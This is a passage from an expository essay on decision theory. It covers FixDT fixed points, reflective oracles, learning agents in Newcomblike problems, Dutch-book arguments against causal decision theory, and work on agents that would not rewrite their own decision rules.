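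An agent using the same method goes right in the left-right problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A traveller using it stays in Damascus if Death foresees the act itself. FixDT requires only that the agent's belief about its act be correct, whereas ratifiability also requires the act to be causally best given that belief.

All this assumes that b correctly describes how the world responds, and the agent may be unable to learn that. Suppose the arm simply copies the robot's credence, taking the $10 with probability q. The robot gives half its confidence to this true hypothesis and half to a false one, on which the chance of taking the $10 is always q/2. Averaging them gives

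b(q) = 0.5q + 0.25q = 0.75q,

and only q = 0 passes the test. The robot takes the $5 every day. Both hypotheses predict this correctly, so neither gains on the other. Garrabrant's rich trader stayed rich in much the same way.

The robot does better with the arm that takes the $10 whenever q is above 1/2. The average is then 0.5 + 0.25q, which equals q when q is 2/3. The robot adopts that credence because its expected payoff is more than $5, and the arm then takes the $10 every time. The true hypothesis gave this a probability of 1 and the false one only 1/3, so the true one gains weight and q rises towards 1.

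This works because certainty of the $10 is an *attractive* fixed point: when the robot's belief is close to it, what actually happens is even closer. If events move away from a fixed point whenever the belief is slightly off, the evidence counts against that fixed point. The best fixed point need not be attractive. Even an attractive one disappears in this example if the false hypothesis starts with more than two-thirds of the robot's confidence. A designer could make the arm favour whichever bill was better, but then the arm would be making the decision.

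A defender of FixDT can say that every learner leaves some strange possibilities untested, and that nobody faults a person for never checking whether an odd ritual would bring about utopia. That is a reasonable excuse for missing a remote possibility, but not for failing to test an option as ordinary as taking the $10 bill instead of the $5 bill.

### Programs that predict each other

So far, only one party has been trying to predict the other. When both try, consistent predictions may seem impossible. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. If two deterministic programs could each predict the other, whichever was about to lose would switch. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither ever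 finishes.

They propose an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

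A CDT agent can use the oracle to choose. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of its two actions. It then asks whether this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. If the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1, the probability is 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. The agent doesn't have to simulate its world, which could contain other agents simulating it in turn.

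Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this type that share an oracle always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game arises from some reflective oracle. An oracle therefore makes the agents' predictions of each other consistent, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose that in the left-right problem, the predictor runs the agent's program with the same oracle. Depending on which reflective oracle they share, the program may go right and get $10, go left and get $5, or go right a third of the time.

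Fallenstein and colleagues give the agent a model of what each of its acts would cause, so their method doesn't show how a program could derive its counterfactuals. Jessica Taylor's conditional oracles are a counterpart to this method for evidential decision theory, and they led an EDT agent to take the $10.

Real programs don't have oracles, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses about their answers that eventually stop changing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives this as a distant reason to think that they could describe real agents. It also says that the assumption that all the players use the same oracle is hard to justify. The assumption matters in the left-right problem because a predictor with a different oracle might expect the agent to go left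 when it goes right.

### Where a learning agent can settle

A learner that never reasons about its own choice can still end up at one of these equilibria. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that estimate each action's value from past rewards and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The reward in their environments can depend on both the action the agent takes and its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their example, other drivers may cut in front of a driverless car more often if they know that it always drives cautiously.

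The earlier result that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy has a short proof. Suppose the agent's policy settles down while it still explores every action from time to time, and in the long run it almost always chooses an action with the highest estimate. Its estimates then approach the true values of the actions under that policy. If it regularly took an action with a lower value than another, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would switch. So every action it still takes regularly must be among the best, given the policy.

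Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem in which one box holds 5 and the predictor puts 10 in the other, opaque box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. Under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10. An agent that stopped exploring could settle on taking only the opaque box, because it would no longer be comparing the two actions.

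In a game with the same structure as the left-right problem, Bell and colleagues find three ratifiable policies, one of which is a mixture with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. A learner that usually goes left finds nothing when it explores the right, so it can settle on the $5 even though it tries both sides.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the effects of actions vary continuously with the policy, but the agent may never reach one. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death foresees only the probabilities and both cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours one action and explores less and less can't adopt this policy, so it never settles. A learner that makes its choices gradually less random can settle on a mixture. Bell and colleagues found that such learners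 reliably did so in a less symmetrical version of the problem if the randomness decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time, and proved that this second type of learner almost surely never settles on it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of learning only the values of actions. In the left-right problem, an agent that did this would compare always going left, which pays $5, with always going right, which pays $10. Bell and colleagues agree that learning the value of each policy would in principle avoid the failures they found, but say it isn't yet clear how practical this is.

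## Does an agent lose money if its causal and evidential expectations differ?

Suppose someone thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning a race and also a 60% chance of not winning it. A bookmaker offers him two tickets for 55 cents each, one that pays $1 if the horse wins and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. He values each ticket at 60 cents, so he buys both, but he pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not the horse wins. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts and that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers often use Dutch books to argue that beliefs should obey the probability axioms.

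Demski used a Dutch book to argue that CDT should equal EDT, in the sense that an agent's causal and evidential expectations for an action should be equal. He again uses "CDT" in his broad sense, so his argument also applies to FDT and permissive CDT.

### Betting on survival

Demski's first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses Death in Damascus. If we ignore the cost of travel, a CDT agent is equally likely to choose either city, and while it is choosing, it thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving.

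The bookmaker lets the agent add a side bet to its choice. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives, so its causal expectation is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent accepts. After the agent acts, but before it learns anything else, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for 3 if it survives. The agent now knows which city it is in, so it is sure that Death is there too. It expects never to have to pay, so it accepts. If the agent survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, and if it dies, neither is made, so it loses 0.5 either way.

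Even if the agent foresees the second offer, the side bet still looks worth 0.5, because the agent knows that the bookmaker will make that offer, and that it will accept, whether or not it takes the side bet.

### A contract on the $10

In 2020, Demski gave a more general version in which the agent buys a contract before its decision and sells it during the decision. Take an action a whose evidential expectation is higher than its causal expectation. The contract pays the agent's utility minus E[U | do(a)] if the agent takes a, and is void otherwise. (If the causal expectation is the higher one, the contract pays the same difference with the sign reversed.)

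Before the decision, the agent treats its own future action like any other event it is unsure about. It therefore values the contract at

P(a) × (E[U | a] − E[U | do(a)]).

During the decision, the agent uses causal expectations. If it considers taking a, it expects a utility of E[U | do(a)], so it expects the contract to pay nothing. If it considers another action, the contract is void. Either way, the agent values the contract at zero and will sell it for any positive price.

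In the 5-and-10 problem, for example, suppose an agent that follows permissive CDT falsely believes that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. It hasn't finished working out what it will do, and gives a 1% probability to taking the $10. It also believes that if it turns out to take the $10, it will get $10. The causal expectation of taking the $10 is therefore 0, and the evidential expectation is 10. If the agent takes the $10 bill, the contract pays whatever that bill brings.

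1. Before the decision, the agent values the contract at 0.01 × $10 = 10 cents. The bookmaker sells it for 8 cents.
2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 4 cents.
3. If the agent takes the $5, the contract is void, so it expects $5.04 if it sells and $5 if it doesn't.
4. If it takes the $10, it expects both the bill and the contract to bring nothing, so it expects 4 cents if it sells and nothing if it doesn't.
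5. The agent takes the $5 and sells. It has lost 4 cents on the contract, and would have lost the same amount if it had taken the $10 and sold.

The bookmaker doesn't need inside information, which would let it make money from even a rational agent. It needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability for the action, and the agent knows these too. The agent also learns nothing between the two trades that could justify changing its mind. Demski adds that even if it did learn something, it would sell the contract regardless of what it learned, so it shouldn't have bought it.

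### Can the agent refuse the contract?

An agent has a reason not to buy a contract for 8 cents if it expects to sell it for 4. The bookmaker can overcome this with the method from 2019. During the decision, he offers the agent 4 cents for a promise to pay whatever the $10 bill brings if the agent takes it. He makes this offer whether or not the agent holds the contract, and the agent foresees that it will accept. Without the contract, it expects to gain 4 cents and owe 10 on average, a loss of 6. With the contract, whose payout covers the promise, it pays 8 cents and gets 4 back, a certain loss of 4. The agent therefore buys the contract because it expects to lose less that way.

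Commenters raised a better objection, about the source of the 1%. Suppose the agent's hand sometimes slips, so that it has a 1% chance of taking the $10 after deciding on the $5. The contract is then still worth 10 cents after that decision, and a CDT agent that treats its decision and its movement as separate events won't sell it for 4 cents. Demski replies that this agent escapes the Dutch book, but that CDT still recommends the losing trades, because a theory of rational choice should also evaluate the acts of agents that sometimes act at random. That reply assumes that the movement itself is what should be evaluated, which a causal decision theorist needn't accept. The commenters' objection is weaker when the agent is uncertain only because it hasn't finished its calculation, as with a logical inductor.

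The contracts might also change the decision they are about. One commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* considered the fork in the road where healthy agents go left and only damaged ones go right. The commenter supposed that a bookmaker could profit from the agent's mistaken view of the right-hand road only by offering a bet that made going right worthwhile. Healthy agents would then go right too, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage.

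Demski answered by making the prices tiny. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the decision, the agent pays one millionth of a unit of utility for a contract that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has struck. During the decision, it sells the contract for a tenth of a millionth. It has lost nine-tenths of a millionth, and neither trade was large enough to tempt it to go right. Demski concedes that small stakes may not always be enough, and that he assumes buying the contract doesn't affect the later choice. Ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption.

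### The agent that is certain

The less likely the agent thinks an action is, the less a bookmaker can make from it. In the example, the contract on the $10 is worth 10 cents if the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of taking that bill, 1 cent if it thinks the chance is 0.1%, and nothing if it is certain it will take the $5. The certain agent won't pay anything for the contract, so it can believe forever that the $10 would bring nothing without losing money to the bookmaker. Demski's Dutch book therefore can't correct the agent's error in the original 5-and-10 problem, where the agent has this certainty.

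He accepts this limit. If an agent knows exactly what it will do, he says, the argument shows only that its two expectations should agree for the action it takes, and permissive CDT already requires that. He also tried reversing the trades for an action with zero probability. The bookmaker pays the agent a little to accept a contract on the $10, and later offers to cancel it for a fee. If a CDT agent were to take the $10, it would rather pay the fee than keep the contract. But it takes the $5, which voids the contract for free, and the bookmaker loses what he paid.

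Demski argues that realistic agents are seldom certain of their choices. For agents that use a logical inductor, he suggests a weaker standard, under which an agent may lose some money to bookmakers but not an unlimited amount. He expects the causal and evidential expectations to converge for any easily computed series of actions whose probability, just before each decision, stays above some fixed positive level. A far-sighted agent would also have a reason to keep that probability up. If its conditional beliefs imply that taking the $10 bill yields $10 and its counterfactual beliefs imply that it yields nothing, learning which are right could be very valuable. An agent that fears a trap, or doesn't care about the future, has no such reason, and its two expectations may differ forever. In *When is CDT Dutch Bookable*, Demski asked for a general theorem and its exact assumptions.

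### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to make money from a CDT agent. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both the seller and the buyer think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

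Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains $3 unless she predicted he would buy it, so

P(first box is full) = p₀ + p₂
P(second box is full) = p₀ + p₁.

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and buying that box has a causal expectation of at least

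0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Buying nothing is worth 0, so a CDT agent buys a box. But whichever box he buys, the seller has probably foreseen it, and the box is full only 25% of the time. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Before choosing, an EDT agent calculates its expected payoff given that it buys, and so it buys nothing. The CDT agent reaches the same figure once it has paid.

In Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can say that the agent did as well as it could, given that the box was already empty. Here the buyer could have kept his money by walking away. The seller also has a motive to set up the scheme, and she doesn't need to be a very good predictor. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 10 cents from one of the boxes, but loses 12 cents on average.

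Being certain of his choice doesn't protect this agent as it did in the 5-and-10 problem. If he is sure he will buy one box, he thinks the other is at least 75% likely to be full, and prefers that one. If he is sure he will buy neither, he thinks each is at least 75% likely to be full, and wants to buy one. Whatever he is sure he will do, he prefers something else, so he can't settle on a choice that keeps his money safe.

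The average loss still depends on which expectation is right, and the two theories disagree about that. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a guaranteed loss. They add a stage before the sale, because a buyer who could return the box afterwards for a small fee would foresee returning it and wouldn't buy. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents.

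On Monday, the buyer treats his choice on Tuesday as an event to predict. He knows he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents to avoid that. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers. An EDT agent who expected to become a CDT agent by Tuesday would also pay, so Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the loss of the 20 cents to the purchase expected on Tuesday.

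### How a causal decision theorist might respond

A buyer who could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain 50 cents on average by choosing a box at random. But CDT never requires him to toss it, because the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the better one. The seller can also give him a reason to avoid the toss by emptying both boxes if she sees one. And if the buyer is a deterministic program whose code she has read, he has no private source of randomness.

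Requiring the buyer's choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. Once he has decided on one box, the other looks better, and once he has decided to buy nothing, both look worth buying. The only ratifiable option is to pick one of the two boxes at random, with equal probability, so that the seller can't predict which he will buy. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, no option is ratifiable.

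Another repair is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing on Tuesday is certain to leave him better off than paying. The rule doesn't stop him from buying a box when the sale has only one stage, and it has odd effects in other problems. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, it could still have influenced the prediction by committing to take one box. So on one reading of the rule, it should take one box on Saturday because it had an unrelated decision to make before the scan.

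The most promising repair gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, and has him judge each option by its expected value on the distribution that is worst for it. Suppose the first box is 75% likely to be empty on one distribution, and the second box is 75% likely to be empty on another. Buying either box then has a worst-case expected value of −25 cents, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because on every distribution that is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The repair therefore preserves the main argument for CDT, although it no longer gives each option a single expected utility, as CDT originally did.

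Causal decision theorists can object that EDT's advice also changes over time. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit to taking one box, but would take both once it saw the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that this agent learns something in between, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change in the CDT agent's view. This seems right, and it makes the 20 cents harder to excuse than an ordinary change of mind.

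### Does losing money prove irrationality?

Ahmed, who also uses bets under determinism to argue against CDT, proposed another Dutch book called Psycho Insurance. An agent first decides whether to press a button. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor predicted this, and wins $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, which wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't.

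| Plan | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

At the second stage, the agent trusts the predictor and bets. If the agent thought at the first stage that the predictor had probably expected it to press, pressing would have the higher causal expectation. The agent would then press, bet and lose 50 cents for certain, though it could have lost nothing by doing neither.

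Schwarz replies that the agent should give up its first opinion about the prediction as it deliberates. If the agent decides not to press, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and expects to win 50 cents by betting. That is the best self-confirming belief available, so a version of CDT that requires the agent to settle on the best one avoids the loss.

Even a CDT that allows any self-confirming belief may avoid the loss. Suppose the agent is sure it will press. Had it not pressed, the prediction would have been wrong. If the agent would also have realised this, it wouldn't have bet, and would have broken even instead of losing 50 cents. So pressing wouldn't look best. Schwarz doesn't claim that this is the only reasonable way to evaluate the counterfactual. His reply works because the agent in Psycho Insurance can settle on a good self-confirming belief, while the buyer of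 the two boxes has none.

Schwarz defends CDT even in a case where agents who follow it are sure to lose money. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which two players each decide whether to open a box. Opening it wins the opener $60 if a coin landed heads, and costs each player $40 if it landed tails. CDT recommends opening, because it gains a player $10 on average whatever the other does. Each player can also pay $65 for a bet that pays $140 on tails, which is less than the bet's average payout of $70. If the players are identical CDT agents, both open and both bet. Each then loses $5 on heads (60 − 65 = −5) and $5 on tails (−80 + 75 = −5). Schwarz still thinks CDT is right, since neither player could have done better given what the other did. This defence is as strong as the ordinary case for defecting against a copy of oneself.

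Philosophers also disagree about what Dutch books show in general. Mahtani argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the probability axioms meet this condition, but the one for Reflection, the principle that present beliefs should fit the beliefs one expects to have later, does not.

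Agents who follow EDT can also face Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, and erases her memory in between. When asked how likely it is that the coin landed heads, "thirders" answer 1/3 and "halfers" answer 1/2. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reports Dutch books against thirders who follow EDT, and against both thirders and halfers who follow CDT. Answering 1/2 therefore lets an agent avoid a Dutch book if she follows EDT, but not if she follows CDT. The paper argues that CDT is vulnerable because it lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice, which was also the complaint about Ahmed's bet on the past.

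### A game in which EDT does worse

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which evidentialists end up poorer. It is a reply to an argument evidentialists often make, that their theory must be right because its followers predictably end up richer. In the game, a player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon that can't see the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are as follows.

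| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess the coin's result correctly. Before the game, it predicted almost infallibly what the player would announce for each result. If the player plans to announce the same thing either way, the announcement reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon guesses at random. It also guesses at random if the player announces something it didn't predict for either result.

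On heads, every theory recommends "up", because the worst result of saying "up" is better than the best result of saying "down". The theories differ on tails.

| After tails | Demon expected "up" on tails | Demon expected "down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player says "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Player says "down" | 22 | 44 |

An EDT player expects the demon to have foreseen her choice, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "down". Her announcements then reveal the coin. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

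Gallow's version of CDT in effect adds up each row and chooses the row with the larger total. Since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44, a player who follows it says "up" on tails as well, so the demon has to guess at random. The player averages (40 + 400)/2 = 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

In an earlier example by Ian Wells, evidentialists also do worse. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair because the EDT and CDT players began with different beliefs about what they would do later. Weatherson doubts that this is a good objection, because the two kinds of agent also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem. His own game avoids the objection, since players who see tails have the same beliefs whichever theory they follow.

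He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is right, and its followers still earn less than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the 400 with any number between 0 and 60, the EDT player earns more, although neither player's choices change. The 400 is available only on heads, where the theories agree, so it is little evidence of which theory is better on tails.

Weatherson's game undermines the general argument from wealth, but it isn't a Dutch book against the evidentialist. She gains 42 on average and never pays to avoid her own later choice. Demski argues that EDT agents won't want to change their later choices in problems where the payoff depends only on the actions they actually take. But Weatherson's demon responds to the player's whole plan, so what she would have said on tails affects what she gets on heads. Before the toss, she would pay up to 85 to commit to saying "up" on both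 heads and tails.

### Matching expectations without calculating them

Demski's Dutch book shows, at most, that an agent's causal and evidential expectations shouldn't differ. It doesn't show which one is wrong when they do. In the worked example, the evidential expectation of 10 for taking the $10 was correct, and the causal expectation of 0 was wrong. At Troll Bridge, the EDT agent's expectation of −10 was wrong, and a causal agent could correctly expect 10.

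In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore proposes a compromise, which he calls *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*. The agent's counterfactual expectations should come to match its evidential ones, but the agent shouldn't calculate them from its conditional probabilities. Such a theory would start from permissive CDT's basic counterfactuals and add enough constraints to make the two expectations converge as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback.

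Suppose such an agent's causal and evidential expectations for crossing the bridge are both 10. A bookmaker then has no difference between them to exploit. As with permissive CDT, a proof that crossing brings −10 needn't change the causal expectation, so the agent would cross anyway and the Löbian argument fails. The agent never loses money, because the two expectations differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises.

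The constraints must correct the false belief about the $10 without letting a proof about crossing automatically change the counterfactual. Demski hasn't found axioms that do both. His other idea is to change the bets. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing brings −10 makes shares in "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless, so the price of a conditional bet on getting 10 falls to zero.

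Demski would like conditional bets to be a basic kind of contract. A trader would still get her money back if the agent didn't cross, but a proof alone wouldn't determine the price. If the bridge never exploded when the agent crossed, the market could keep pricing a crossing at 10. This would let the agent learn from experience in a way that permissive CDT doesn't. It would also require giving up the formula P(A and B)/P(B) even when P(B) isn't zero, which is more than most critics of that formula have wanted.

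He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone might already have worked out roughly this kind of contract, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it. An agent using it would probably still need the chicken rule for the case in the 5-and-10 problem where it is certain of its choice.

An agent whose counterfactuals match its conditional expectations takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows more than the agent about what the agent will choose. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, Demski argues, the agent's own knowledge already accounts for the correlation, and the agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent that took one box in this second case would be open to his Dutch book. He calls this unfortunate and thinks such problems also need an updateless theory.

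In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would not want to rewrite its own decision rule, a property they call *tiling*. CDT lacks this property because a CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would want to change its rule. They sketch proofs that updateless agents have it under certain assumptions. These agents use conditional expectations, so the results don't depend on a new account of counterfactuals.

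One of the assumptions excludes a problem much like the 5-and-10 problem. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. The experimenter tells it which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose an updateless agent evaluates one choice at a time and assigns probability r to pressing red in the other round. It values red at 5r and green at 10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is above 2/3, and it can end up with $5 because it expected to press red. An agent that chose a plan for both rounds at once would press green twice, but Demski and colleagues point out that a powerful agent can't realistically choose its whole plan in advance. Their first proof assumes that an agent making one choice at a time never gets stuck in this way. They find that assumption too strong and try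 to replace it with weaker ones that require the agent to reason about its own later choices.
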